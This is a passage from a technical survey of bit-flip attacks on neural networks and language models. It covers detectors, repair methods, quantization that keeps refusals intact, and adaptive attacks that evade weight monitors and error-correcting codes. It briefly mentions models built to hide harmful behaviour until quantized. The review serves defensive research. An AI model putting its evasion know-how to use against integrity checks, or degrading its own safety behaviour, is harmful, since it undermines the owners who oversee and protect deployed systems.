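Li and colleagues set every weight in a flagged group to zero. Ten flips had cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, and zeroing the flagged groups raised it to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128. The smaller groups lose fewer good weights but need four times as many signatures. The abstract's figure of more than 69% does not match these results.

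LM-Fix stores weighted sums of the weights, which let it recover exact values. Suppose a row holds the weights 4, 7 and 2, and the owner has stored their sum, 13. If the second weight is damaged, its original value must be 13 − 4 − 2 = 7. Repairing more weights takes more sums, each with different multipliers. LM-Fix can repair up to 50 weights per layer, using 1.9% to 5% more memory, and works more than 100 times faster than a full reload. If errors keep returning, it alerts an administrator.

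BARE-AI resets weights that lie far outside a layer's normal range to the layer's average. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 5.2% to 72.5%, close to its normal 75.3%. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack. For 100 sign flips in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the paper reports a repaired accuracy of 94.1% in one place and 46.9% in another. The lower figure is more believable because flipping the sign of a floating-point weight doesn't change its size, so the method can hardly distinguish a flipped large weight from an undamaged one.

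BitFlipScope searches for the damaged part of a language model after something else has detected the damage. If the owner has a clean copy, it runs the same text through both models and finds the first block of layers where their internal values differ. It then narrows the search to part of that block and compares individual weights only there. In one example, this reduced the number of comparisons from 1.88 billion to 16.8 million. Copying back the clean weights restored the model completely.

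Without a clean copy, BitFlipScope strengthens and weakens each block in turn. A block in a language model adds its result $F_i(h_i)$ to the values $h_i$ it receives, so the test multiplies that result by a factor $\alpha$:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha F_i(h_i).$$

Small changes to $\alpha$ have little effect on the loss in a healthy block, but in a damaged block the loss rises sharply when $\alpha$ is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. The method tries eight values of $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 1.4 on 256 exam questions with known answers, adds up the changes in loss for each block, and flags any block whose total is far higher than the rest.

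This method found the damaged block in all eight single-flip tests, four on Llama 3.2 3B and four on Llama 3.1 8B, and did not flag any block of an undamaged 3B model. Switching off the damaged block raised the 3B model's MMLU score from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the flip. The 8B model's score rose from 3.9% to 56%, compared with 69% before the flip. These flips came from an attack that looks for the most damaging bits, so the results show that the method can locate catastrophic damage. A flip that changes only a few answers would affect the loss much less.

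### Watch less, or check less often?

An owner can spend less computer time on checking by watching fewer weights or checking less often. A full check that takes $c$ seconds and runs every $T$ seconds uses a share $c/T$ of the computer's time, and a flip goes unnoticed for $T/2$ seconds on average. For example, a 0.1-second check that runs every ten seconds uses 1% of the time, with an average delay of five seconds.

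If the owner watched only the most sensitive tenth of the weights, they could check them every second for the same 1%. The average delay in detecting a change to those weights would fall to half a second, but the owner would never learn of changes to the other nine-tenths. A few more seconds of delay is usually acceptable for a chatbot, but might not be for a car's vision system.

Watching the whole network already takes so little storage and time that watching only selected layers saves hardly anything. In Javaheripi and Koushanfar's comparison on ResNet-18, watching seven selected layers instead of using RADAR on the whole network reduced storage from 5.6 to 1.8 kilobytes and the slowdown from 1.83% to 0.01%. Saving less than 2% of the running time is a poor reason to leave 14 of 21 layers unwatched, unless the device can't tolerate even that slowdown. *SANAI*'s checker avoids this choice,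 but it requires new chips.

Checking everything less often is also risky, because an attack can succeed between checks. Tahmasivand and colleagues consider intervals of a few minutes acceptable because Rowhammer is slow, citing *GPUHammer*, where producing a useful flip took about 30 hours per memory bank. But an attacker can spend much of that time finding weak memory cells before touching the model. After that search, *DeepHammer* needed only minutes to ruin the networks it attacked, and *GPUThor* has since found far more bits to flip. LM-Fix is safer in its stricter mode, which holds back each response until the model has passed the test.

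A sensitivity map could still help decide how thoroughly to check each part of a model. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest longer tests for risky layers and shorter ones elsewhere, so that every layer gets some coverage, but they have not tried this.

### What if the attacker avoids the watched weights?

Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers the detector watches. They keep the order in which the hash reads the weights secret, so that the attacker cannot choose changes that leave the hash the same. This protects only the watched layers. Their tests also used ordinary progressive bit search, which is not designed to avoid those layers, so the 100% detection rates do not show whether an attacker could escape detection by changing only the other layers.

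RADAR covers every layer, so an attacker trying to evade it has to avoid flipping the top bits instead. Li and colleagues found that this took about 30 flips on ResNet-20 rather than ten, and that a third signature bit could detect those flips too. They also tested an attacker who added ten more flips to cancel out changes in the group sums. This worked well when each group contained neighbouring weights, but detection stayed near its usual level when the weights in each group were scattered and the grouping was secret.

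BARE-AI checks activations because damage should show up there whichever weight is flipped. Rahaman and colleagues tested attacks designed to keep the activations looking normal, and detection accuracy was still 94.3% on ResNet-18 and 93.8% on the image classifier ViT-B. They also set different thresholds on each device and varied the timing of the checks so that an attacker could not plan around a fixed limit. They did not test these adaptive attacks on language models, where detection was already weaker.

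Karamat and colleagues raise a similar objection to LM-Fix. A single fixed test text may leave some neurons inactive, and an attacker who knows the text could target the weights it does not exercise. The two published attacks that LM-Fix caught were not designed to avoid its test.

*SANAI* checks the top seven bits of every weight, so an attacker can't evade it by targeting unchecked weights. Changes to these bits would go undetected only if at least five flips in one block together formed another valid codeword. This is very difficult with Rowhammer, which can flip only certain bits. The checker protects less well against an attacker who can write to memory freely, because the secret mask over the check bits is weaker than a cryptographic signature.

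## Can compression spare the weights that a model's safety behaviour depends on?

The defences described so far deal with bits that change after the owner has stored the model. Compression changes the weights before that, and the owner does it on purpose. When an owner quantizes a language model from 16 bits per weight to 4, rounding error may cause the model to answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, even without an intruder. The owner chooses the method, knows the final value of each weight, and can test the compressed model before anyone uses it.

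If the owner could find the safety-critical weights, the ones that most affect refusals when changed, compression could round them less, as Critical Weight Protection does, or repair them afterwards, as Q-resafe does. Two other methods change what the quantizer tries to preserve, without selecting any weights.

An attacker can also prepare a model whose harmful behaviour stays hidden until a user quantizes it, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Q-resafe*. The tests below do not cover this separate threat.

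### Why rounding can weaken refusals

In the earlier example layer, where the largest weight is 0.254, 8-bit rounding moves a weight by at most 0.001. A 4-bit integer has only 16 possible values, from −8 to 7, so the scale rises to about 0.036 and rounding can move a weight by up to about 0.018. Common 4-bit methods reduce this error by using separate scales for small groups of weights, but it is still much larger than at 8 bits.

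Most quantizers choose their settings to keep each layer's output close to the original on some sample text, called calibration data. If $W$ holds the weights, $X$ the incoming activations and $Q(W)$ the rounded weights, they try to minimize

$$\lVert WX - Q(W)X \rVert^2 .$$

If the sample text contains no harmful requests, an error that affects only refusals adds nothing to this total.

Measuring perplexity can miss the problem too. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the chat version, which was trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The base model had a perplexity of 6.14 and scored 50.3% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. The chat model had a worse perplexity, 7.23, but scored 62.6%. Rounding that moved the chat model partway back towards the base model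 could therefore improve its perplexity while making it less safe.

According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantization usually weakens safety but sometimes makes a model refuse more. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested five quantization methods on three chat models with seven or eight billion weights. Models quantized with the two 8-bit methods that set their scales while the model runs stayed close to the originals. AWQ, a popular 4-bit method, did little harm in English, but in Korean it cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests by more than five percentage points in two of the three models.

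### Scoring weights for safety

Critical Weight Protection starts from the squared gradient of each weight, averaged over $N$ examples:

$$I(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial w}\right)^2 .$$

Squaring keeps positive and negative gradients from cancelling. The method computes this average once on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and once on ordinary instructions, then subtracts one from the other:

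$$\text{SafeScore}(w) = I_{\text{safe}}(w) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(w).$$

The constant $\beta$ is 1 in the main experiments. Suppose one weight scores 0.04 for safety and 0.01 for general ability, and another scores 0.05 and 0.09. A map of accuracy damage would rank the second weight higher. The safety map gives the first weight 0.03 and the second −0.04, so it ranks the first higher, even though the second has the higher safety score.

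The subtraction therefore finds weights that matter more to safety than to general ability, which may not be the weights that safety depends on most. If refusals rely on weights that are also used for ordinary language, this score could leave those weights unprotected from rounding. The final ranking also adds a similar score for fairness, based on pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, so it doesn't reflect safety alone.

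Q-resafe multiplies each weight by its gradient, a score described earlier, and averages the result over the calibration data:

$$\text{SafeScore}(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w}\right| .$$

This formula has no term for safety, so only the choice of examples can make the result a safety map. Some of the experiments use harmless conversations as calibration data, and scores computed from those would be close to an ordinary accuracy map. The paper's appendix describes another data set of both harmful and harmless examples for finding the safety-critical weights.

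Neither score includes how far rounding will move a weight, which the owner can calculate exactly. With 4-bit rounding in the example layer, a weight of 0.074 moves by 0.0014 and a weight of 0.091 by 0.018. If both have the same gradient, rounding the second does about 12 times as much damage as rounding the first, according to the straight-line estimate. Critical Weight Protection would give them the same score, and Q-resafe's scores would differ by less than a quarter.

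### Keeping selected weights at 16 bits

Critical Weight Protection needs no training. It computes the scores from 128 examples per data set, keeps the top 60% of weights in 16-bit floating point, and uses AWQ to convert the other 40% to 4-bit integers. Al Hakim and colleagues then sent each model 315 harmful requests per language, three times each, and had another language model judge the replies.

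| Model and language | Safe replies, original | Safe replies, plain AWQ | Safe replies, 60% of weights protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
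| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

The biggest gains are too large for the explanation the paper gives. Keeping weights at their original precision should at best reproduce the original model, and the original Llama gave safe replies to only 15.2% of the Korean requests. The judge marked another 58.1% of its Korean replies as invalid, meaning nonsensical or irrelevant. For the compressed model's safe share to reach 66.1%, its invalid share must have been at least 24 points lower, so it gave more usable Korean answers than the original. A difference in how the two models generated their replies might explain this.

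Protecting so many weights also gives up most of the compression. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, more than an ordinary 8-bit model uses. The next table compares the options for Llama-3.1-8B. The sizes are calculated from the bit widths and exclude the record of which weights are protected, which would add at most one bit per weight. The two attack columns show the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully in two English tests, Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI.

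| Format | Average bits per weight | Approximate size | Attack success, Do-Not-Answer | Attack success, HEx-PHI | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 16 GB | 6.1% | 9.7% | 76.5% |
| Plain AWQ | 4 | 4 GB | 6.0% | 9.0% | 75.9% |
| AWQ, 20% protected | 6.4 | 6.4 GB | 4.8% | 6.7% | 73.8% |
| LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method | 8 | 8 GB | 5.6% | 8.7% | 76.0% |
| AWQ, 40% protected | 8.8 | 8.8 GB | 5.1% | 7.0% | 76.1% |
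| AWQ, 60% protected | 11.2 | 11.2 GB | 4.3% | 7.3% | 75.7% |

Plain AWQ had done no measurable harm on the two attack tests, so the protection had nothing to restore. On HEx-PHI, the attack success rate fell slightly as the method protected fewer weights, but each step is a difference of one request out of 300. If an owner has room for 11 bits per weight, plain 8-bit storage is simpler and, in these English tests, about as safe as the original.

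The protected models lost no usefulness by the paper's measure, AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The protected Llama won 74.4% of comparisons, the plain AWQ version 72.1%, and the original 66.8%. The protected Gemma and Qwen models also won more often than their originals.

Al Hakim and colleagues compared their score with Q-resafe's on the same Llama model. They report that theirs did better, but the safety results were mixed. Attack success on Do-Not-Answer was lower with Q-resafe's score at all three levels of protection, while attack success on HEx-PHI was lower with theirs. When they reversed their own score to protect the weights most important to general ability, fairness fell below that of plain AWQ, but they did not run this check for safety.

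### Repairing selected weights after quantization

Q-resafe is a four-step repair that trains an already quantized model to behave like the original again. It comes from a different group than the Chen and colleagues who designed FlipGuard.

1. Give each prompt to both the original and the quantized model. Label the original model's reply $y_w$ as the better one and the quantized model's reply $y_l$ as the worse one.
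2. Score the weights and select the top 60%.
3. Train small added matrices, $A$ and $B$, to make the better replies more likely, while a mask $M$ limits the changes to the selected weights.
4. Round the changes to the quantized model's format and add them to its weights. Repeat the scoring every 1,000 training steps.

The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to teach a model to prefer one reply over another:

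$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(c\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_w\mid x)} - c\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_l\mid x)}\right), \qquad Q = Q_0 + \text{Quant}(M\odot AB).$$

Here $\pi_{Q_0}$ and $\pi_Q$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to a reply before and after the repair, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $c$ is a constant. The loss falls when the repair raises the probability of the better reply by a larger factor than it raises that of the worse one. No person has to label the replies, but a prompt teaches the model little about safety if both models answer it safely.

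Chen and colleagues tested two chat models at 4 bits. The three other methods in the table also train the model during or after quantization, and all four used harmless conversations. MT-Bench is a test of usefulness scored from 1 to 10.

| Version | Attack success, Llama-2-7B | MT-Bench, Llama-2-7B | Attack success, Gemma-7B | MT-Bench, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 0.3% | 6.65 | 9.2% | 6.25 |
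| AQLM | 18.5% | 6.40 | 25.3% | 6.12 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 6.71 | 20.7% | 6.28 |
| QLoRA | 42.5% | 6.44 | 39.1% | 6.15 |
| Q-resafe | 1.8% | 7.14 | 10.1% | 6.75 |

The repair brought both models close to their original safety without making them less useful. Restoring safety was harder at lower precision, and attack success on Llama-2-7B rose to 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits.

Further training can weaken refusals by itself, so rounding was not the only cause of the damage. Training the original 16-bit Llama-2-7B on ten harmful examples raised its attack success rate to 50%. When the calibration data contained ten such examples, Q-resafe's rate was 13.5%, while the other three 4-bit versions had rates of 71% to 85%. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, Q-resafe used only the harmful prompts and took its preferred replies from the original model, while the other methods learned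 from the harmful replies.

A version of Q-resafe for AWQ leaves out the training and, like Critical Weight Protection, keeps the selected weights at 16 bits. Chen and colleagues tested it under six settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Changing these settings can be enough to get around refusals. Averaged over the six settings, attack success on Llama-2-7B was 24.6% for the original model, 36.4% for plain 4-bit AWQ and 25.0% with the selected weights protected. On Gemma-7B, the averages were 9.7%, 15.9% and 10.3%.

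These are the clearest signs that keeping some weights precise can prevent a loss of safety, but rounding error may not have caused the loss. Plain AWQ was almost as unsafe at 8 bits as at 4 bits, with an 8-bit average of 34.6% on Llama-2-7B. The 8-bit steps are about 17 times finer, so rounding error should have caused a much smaller loss at 8 bits.

### What the selection step contributes

Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights that Q-resafe may update in Llama-2-7B, which they call $\tau$.

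| Share of weights updated ($\tau$) | Attack success | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0% | 42.2% | none given | 6.4 |

The last row shows what happens without the repair, because by the paper's own definition $\tau = 0$ means that the repair updates no weights. The row also gives no training time, and its scores nearly match those of the unrepaired QLoRA model. The paper, however, describes this row as the result without identifying safety-critical weights, and cites the rise from 1.6% to 42.2% as proof that identifying them is essential. The version without selection is the first row, where the repair updates every weight, and that version was the safest and most useful.

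Selection does save computing time. Updating 60% of the weights instead of all of them took 43% less time and raised attack success by only 0.2 percentage points, which is about one request if the test used all 520 in AdvBench. In another experiment on two quantized models, attack success was 1.5% and 2.4% after ordinary DPO without selection, and 1.6% and 2.4% after Q-resafe. DPO took 9.6 and 3.8 GPU hours, while Q-resafe took 1.2. Most of that saving must come from something other than selection, because Q-resafe took only 2.1 hours in the first experiment even when it updated every weight.

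Chen and colleagues justify selecting weights by citing research suggesting that a model's capabilities are concentrated in a small fraction of them, but their method needs 60% of the weights to work well. They do not compare the top-ranked 60% with a random 60%, so the table cannot show whether the method's performance depends on which weights are selected or only on how many.

### Changing what the quantizer preserves

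Wee and colleagues argue that repairing a model after quantization doesn't address the cause of the problem, which is that the quantizer's objective doesn't include preserving safety. Their method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization, learns rotations and scalings to apply before rounding, rather than ranking the weights. These transformations cancel out, as in Rotated Robustness, so they change only the effect of the rounding errors.

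The method learns them by comparing the quantized model's next-word probabilities $p_Q$ with those of the chat model and the base model:

$$L = \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{chat}}\,\Vert\,p_Q\big)_{\text{top}} - \alpha\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}\,\Vert\,p_Q\big)_{\text{diff}} .$$

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, using the 500 words or word parts to which the chat model gives the highest probabilities. The second pushes it away from the base model, using the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models. This is also a kind of selection, but of outputs instead of weights. The calibration data are 128 samples of Wikipedia text, with no harmful requests.

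The tests used 4 bits for both weights and activations, which is harder than quantizing the weights alone. OSTQuant uses the same rotations and scalings but tunes them without the second term.

| Model | SafetyBench, original | SafetyBench, OSTQuant | SafetyBench, contrastive method | Perplexity, OSTQuant | Perplexity, contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% | 8.29 | 8.41 |
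| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% | 7.28 | 7.56 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% | 8.18 | 8.23 |

The new objective recovered about half of the lost score on Llama 3.1 8B, but its advantage on the other two models was less than a point. Wee and colleagues appear to have chosen $\alpha = 0.75$ and the 500-word limit from SafetyBench results on Llama 3.1 8B, which favours that model. That model's score also rose and fell by a point or more as they varied these settings, so differences of 0.3 or 0.8 points are weak evidence. General ability hardly changed on Llama 3.1 8B, with an average accuracy of 65.5% on 11 other tests, compared with 65.3% for OSTQuant.

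SafetyBench measures whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list, not whether it refuses harmful requests. When Al Hakim and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B with the 4-bit method GPTQ, its SafetyBench score fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, but its attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Wee and colleagues also measured replies to harmful requests, using Qwen2 7B, and their method again did better than the others.

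### Restoring refusals during quantization

Q-realign, from Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), repairs a different kind of damage, which comes from fine-tuning. Companies often fine-tune a public chat model on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals, especially if the data contain harmful examples. Since these companies will probably quantize the model anyway, Q-realign uses that step to restore the refusals.

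In a well-behaved chat model, harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activations, and fine-tuning makes them more alike. The method first trains a simple classifier for each layer of the original chat model. The classifier computes $v\cdot h + b$ from the layer's activations $h$, and the sign of the result shows whether the request looks harmful. While quantizing the fine-tuned model, the method then adjusts the rounding ranges and the scaling of activations to minimize

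$$(1-y)\,\lVert Wh - \hat W\hat h\rVert^2 + y\,\lambda\log\!\left(1+e^{-(v\cdot\hat h+b)}\right).$$

The hats mark quantized values, and $y$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Harmless requests should therefore produce the same outputs as before, and harmful ones should move further into the region the classifier recognizes as harmful. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second goal. Calibration used 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones.

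Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on instructions of which 10% were harmful, then quantized weights and activations to 8 bits.

| Model | Harmful replies, fine-tuned | Harmful replies, after Q-realign | MMLU, fine-tuned | MMLU, after Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |

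With the best competing defence, between 9.8% and 15.0% of these models' replies were harmful. Q-realign took about 40 minutes for a seven-billion-weight model on a single consumer graphics card. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, 13.6% of Llama 2 7B's replies were harmful and its MMLU score fell to 45.4%.

At 4 bits for both weights and activations, harmful replies fell to 2.9%, but the MMLU score also fell, to 28.4%. Tan and colleagues rightly dismiss the low harmful score as meaningless because the model had become incoherent. Other tests can mistake incoherence for harm. One 8-bit method made Gemma-7B produce almost nothing but nonsense, which two of Al Hakim and colleagues' tests recorded as a 100% attack success rate. A compressed model's safety score therefore means little without a measure of usefulness. A model can also score well by refusing too much, and none of the four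 papers reports how often its models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Is selection worth it?

The four methods cannot be ranked from their published scores. The uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B chat model scored 76.5% on SafetyBench in one paper and 62.6% in another, a larger difference than any of the methods made on that test. Q-realign also starts from models that fine-tuning has damaged, so its large improvements do not show how well it would repair rounding error.

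The contrastive method and Q-realign show that an owner can improve safety without finding safety-critical weights, while storing every weight at the same precision of 4 or 8 bits. Keeping selected weights exact would have to improve safety more than these methods do to justify the extra storage. Keeping 60% of the weights exact is certain to bring some benefit whichever ones the owner picks, because it removes their rounding error. If the errors are independent and similar in size, a random choice would cut the squared error in a layer's output by 60% on average.

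A fair test would compare four ways of allocating the same number of bits: by safety ranking, by an accuracy ranking like the one LEAN uses to assign storage widths, at random, and evenly. Neither selection paper reports this comparison for safety. On present evidence, selecting weights saves time when repairing a model, but nobody has shown that it makes a compressed model safer than other uses of the same storage.

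### Freezing the important weights

An owner who has found the safety-critical weights might also freeze them during later fine-tuning, but Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that this did not stop the fine-tuning from weakening a model's safety. A model's behaviour depends on how all its weights work together, so changes to other weights can stop it from refusing harmful requests even if the weights that produced those refusals stay the same.

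None of the four compression papers repeats that test, but Q-resafe gives another reason to doubt a fixed list. Chen and colleagues found that the set of safety-critical weights gradually changes during training, so their method rescores the weights every 1,000 steps. A list made before fine-tuning may therefore be out of date by the end.

### Compressed models and chosen bit flips

None of the four papers tests these compressed models against bit flips chosen by an attacker, and no one else appears to have published such a test. A model that withstands rounding may not withstand an attacker, whose flips can change a weight much more than rounding does.

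Keeping the safety-critical weights in 16-bit floating point may even make them easier to damage. In the example layer, flipping the sign bit of a 4-bit integer changes a weight by about 0.29, whereas flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight of 0.074 turns it into about 4,850. Critical Weight Protection therefore leaves the weights it identifies as most important in the format where a single bit flip can do the most damage. Holding that exponent bit at zero, as FlipGuard does, would prevent the jump, but nobody seems to have tested the two methods together.

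## What can attackers do once they know which weights are protected?

An attacker who knows which weights a defence protects can look for the unprotected weights that do the most damage when flipped, put more errors into one codeword than the error-correcting code can repair, or leave the weights alone and change something else the model depends on. Researchers have measured all three, mostly in simulation and mostly in papers that propose a defence.

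### Moving to the next weights

Suppose the possible flips in a model would raise its loss by $d_1 \ge d_2 \ge d_3$ and so on, and the owner protects against the $k$ most damaging ones. If the effects simply add up, the best attack with $n$ flips now raises the loss by

$$d_{k+1} + d_{k+2} + \dots + d_{k+n} .$$

Protection therefore helps much only if flipping the unprotected weights does far less damage than flipping the protected ones. If the five worst flips do 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 units of damage, blocking the first two cuts the damage of a two-flip attack from 19 to 15. If they do 10, 9, 2, 1 and 1, blocking the first two cuts it from 19 to 3.

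Rahaman and Bhunia measured this on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using a progressive bit search with access to the weights, the gradients and the code. Without a code, every version of the network failed in fewer than 100 bit flips. They then protected the upper four bits of the most sensitive 1% of weights in each version and let the search avoid those bits.

| Training | Weights above threshold | Accuracy after 100 flips | After 200 | After 300 | After 500 |
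|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00% | 93% | 26% | 17% | 10% |
| Ordinary, second network | 1.00% | 95% | 93% | 78% | 10% |
| Piecewise clustering | 0.89% | 95% | 33% | 22% | 14% |
| Curvature penalty | 1.01% | 95% | 31% | 22% | 14% |
| FaR | 1.05% | 95% | 95% | 45% | 12% |
| WCAT | 0.17% | 95% | 95% | 94% | 75% |
| LEAN's range penalty only | 0.13% | 95% | 95% | 77% | 49% |
| LEAN, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.21% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 16% |
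| LEAN, $\lambda = 40$ | 0.11% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Rahaman and Bhunia count a network as broken once its accuracy falls below 90%. The first ordinary network broke at 200 flips, while the LEAN network in the last row survived 500. They trained that LEAN network three times. Two runs kept 94% accuracy after 500 flips, and the other still had 94% after 300 but fell to chance by 500.

The result depended on both the number of weights above the threshold and the damage that weights just outside the code could do, as the formula suggests. WCAT and the range penalty alone left almost as few weights above the threshold as the full method, but their networks ended at 75% and 49%.

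The two ordinary networks had the same design, training data and type of code, yet after 200 flips one had 26% accuracy and the other 93%, so a single run proves little. (The paper's text describes the second network as also breaking at 200 flips, which contradicts its table.) The gap between them is nearly as large as any between the defences at 200 flips, so the table isn't enough to rank the weaker defences. After 300 flips, one LEAN network had 31% accuracy, while the ordinary network with which it shared its first 190 passes through the data had 78%. LEAN's advantage at 500 flips is more convincing, because both ordinary networks had fallen to chance by then.

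Rahaman and Bhunia treated every flip of a covered bit as repaired instead of simulating the error-correcting code. This assumes that an attacker never gets more than 12 errors into one codeword before the computer corrects them. The table therefore measures only what happens when the attacker moves to other bits.

For an ImageNet ResNet-18 with the same code, the paper reports 83% after 100 flips and 72% after 200 with LEAN, compared with 69% and 41% for the ordinary network. Both LEAN figures exceed the undamaged network's accuracy of 69.9%, so they can't be ordinary accuracy on the same test. They may be percentages of the original accuracy.

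Protecting one bit of every weight leaves the attacker fewer bits to target. When Rahaman and Bhunia compressed the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to about 3.3 bits per weight and protected only the top 1% of weights, accuracy fell to 14% after 100 flips. With a second code over the sign bits, accuracy was still 90% after 500 flips. The same second code was not enough for the compressed ImageNet ResNet-50, which fell to 8% within 100 flips. That network needed a stronger code and more 8-bit weights to keep 59% accuracy after 500 flips, down from about 72%.

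Language models failed sooner. The search flipped sign bits in INT8 language models, again with the top 1% of weights protected. The table gives perplexity.

| Model | Fine-tuning | No flips | 10 flips | 20 flips | 50 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 12.2 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 122 | 210 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | LEAN | 12.6 | 20.8 | 28.5 | 41.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Ordinary | 14.3 | 29.5 | over a million | over a million | over a million |
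| Qwen2-0.5B | LEAN | 14.7 | 15.0 | 115 | over a million | over a million |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Ordinary | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.2 | over a million | over a million |
| Qwen2-1.5B | LEAN | 13.0 | 13.1 | 16.3 | over a million | over a million |

The code helped, since without it perplexity exceeded a million within ten flips in all three models. But both Qwen models still failed within 50 flips, and LEAN made Llama worse for the first 20 flips. The paper calls the smaller Qwen model "still usable" after 20 flips with LEAN. Its perplexity of 115 was about eight times normal and would have counted as a failure in the tests of Rotated Robustness.

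*SANAI* protects 40% of a language model's weights instead of 1%, and reports that an adaptive attack with up to 1.17 million flips did no damage. But the attack flips only sign bits in the top 2% of a single matrix's weights, all of which the code protects and is guaranteed to repair. The test does not show whether a few flips among the other 60% of the model's weights could do serious damage. An attacker can also switch to a goal that the map does not measure, such as making a network misclassify one category of images.

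### Overloading a codeword

An attack can overload an error-correcting code even when it isn't designed to, because the most damaging weights are often close together. *SANAI* first grouped neighbouring weights into codewords of 24, using a code that can repair four errors per codeword. It then applied 500 bit flips chosen by an ordinary progressive bit search to six ResNets. Between 9 and 49 codewords per network had more than four errors. In a separate count on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the worst codeword had 27 errors, an average of more than one per weight.

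The remedy is the secret arrangement mentioned earlier. A key shuffles the weights within each layer before the code groups them, so neighbours usually end up in different codewords. If an attacker makes $F$ flips without knowing the arrangement, and there are $M$ codewords, the expected number of groups of five flips that share a codeword is about

$$\binom{F}{5}\frac{1}{M^4} .$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose five flips, and the second is the probability that the other four land in the same codeword as the first flip. With 1,000 codewords and ten flips, the result is about 2.5 in 10 billion. If neighbouring weights were grouped in the same codeword, five well-placed flips would be enough to make it fail. The paper estimates that a blind attacker would need about 400 flips before any codeword failed, and even then the formula gives less than a 10% chance of a failure.

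A small layer has fewer codewords to spread the errors across. In four tests on compact networks, shuffling reduced the number of overloaded codewords from 17–42 to 0–3. All the remaining ones were in the final layer, where the attack had concentrated its flips.

The clearest comparison comes from the ImageNet ResNet-18 with 10% of its weights protected. *SANAI* applied the same flips under both arrangements.

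| Flips | Accuracy, neighbours grouped | Overloaded codewords | Accuracy, secret arrangement | Overloaded codewords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 74.2% | 2 | 76.1% | 0 |
| 100 | 46.0% | 3 | 75.4% | 0 |
| 250 | 0.0% | 10 | 50.6% | 0 |
| 500 | 0.0% | 14 | 1.5% | 0 |

Shuffling prevented almost all of the damage at 100 flips. At 500 flips, damage to the unprotected weights still ruined the network, so a defence can fail even if it completely solves the overloading problem.

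Some of the other results are less reliable. For each of the four CIFAR networks, *SANAI* lists the same accuracy, to two decimal places, with neighbours grouped as with no protection. The unprotected figures may appear twice by mistake. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, *SANAI* lists five overloaded codewords under the secret arrangement but a maximum of two errors in any codeword. These figures conflict, because a four-error code can repair two errors.

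### An attacker who knows the code

*SANAI* also simulated an attacker who, unlike the one in those tests, planned around the code. The target was Qwen2-0.5B, protected by the twelve-error code. That code repairs any number of sign-bit flips, so the attacker flipped a second bit in some weights, putting 13 errors into each targeted codeword. The undamaged model had a perplexity of 17.65.

| Errors | Perplexity, neighbours grouped and layout public | Perplexity, secret arrangement | Perplexity, secret arrangement with stolen key |
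|---|---|---|---|
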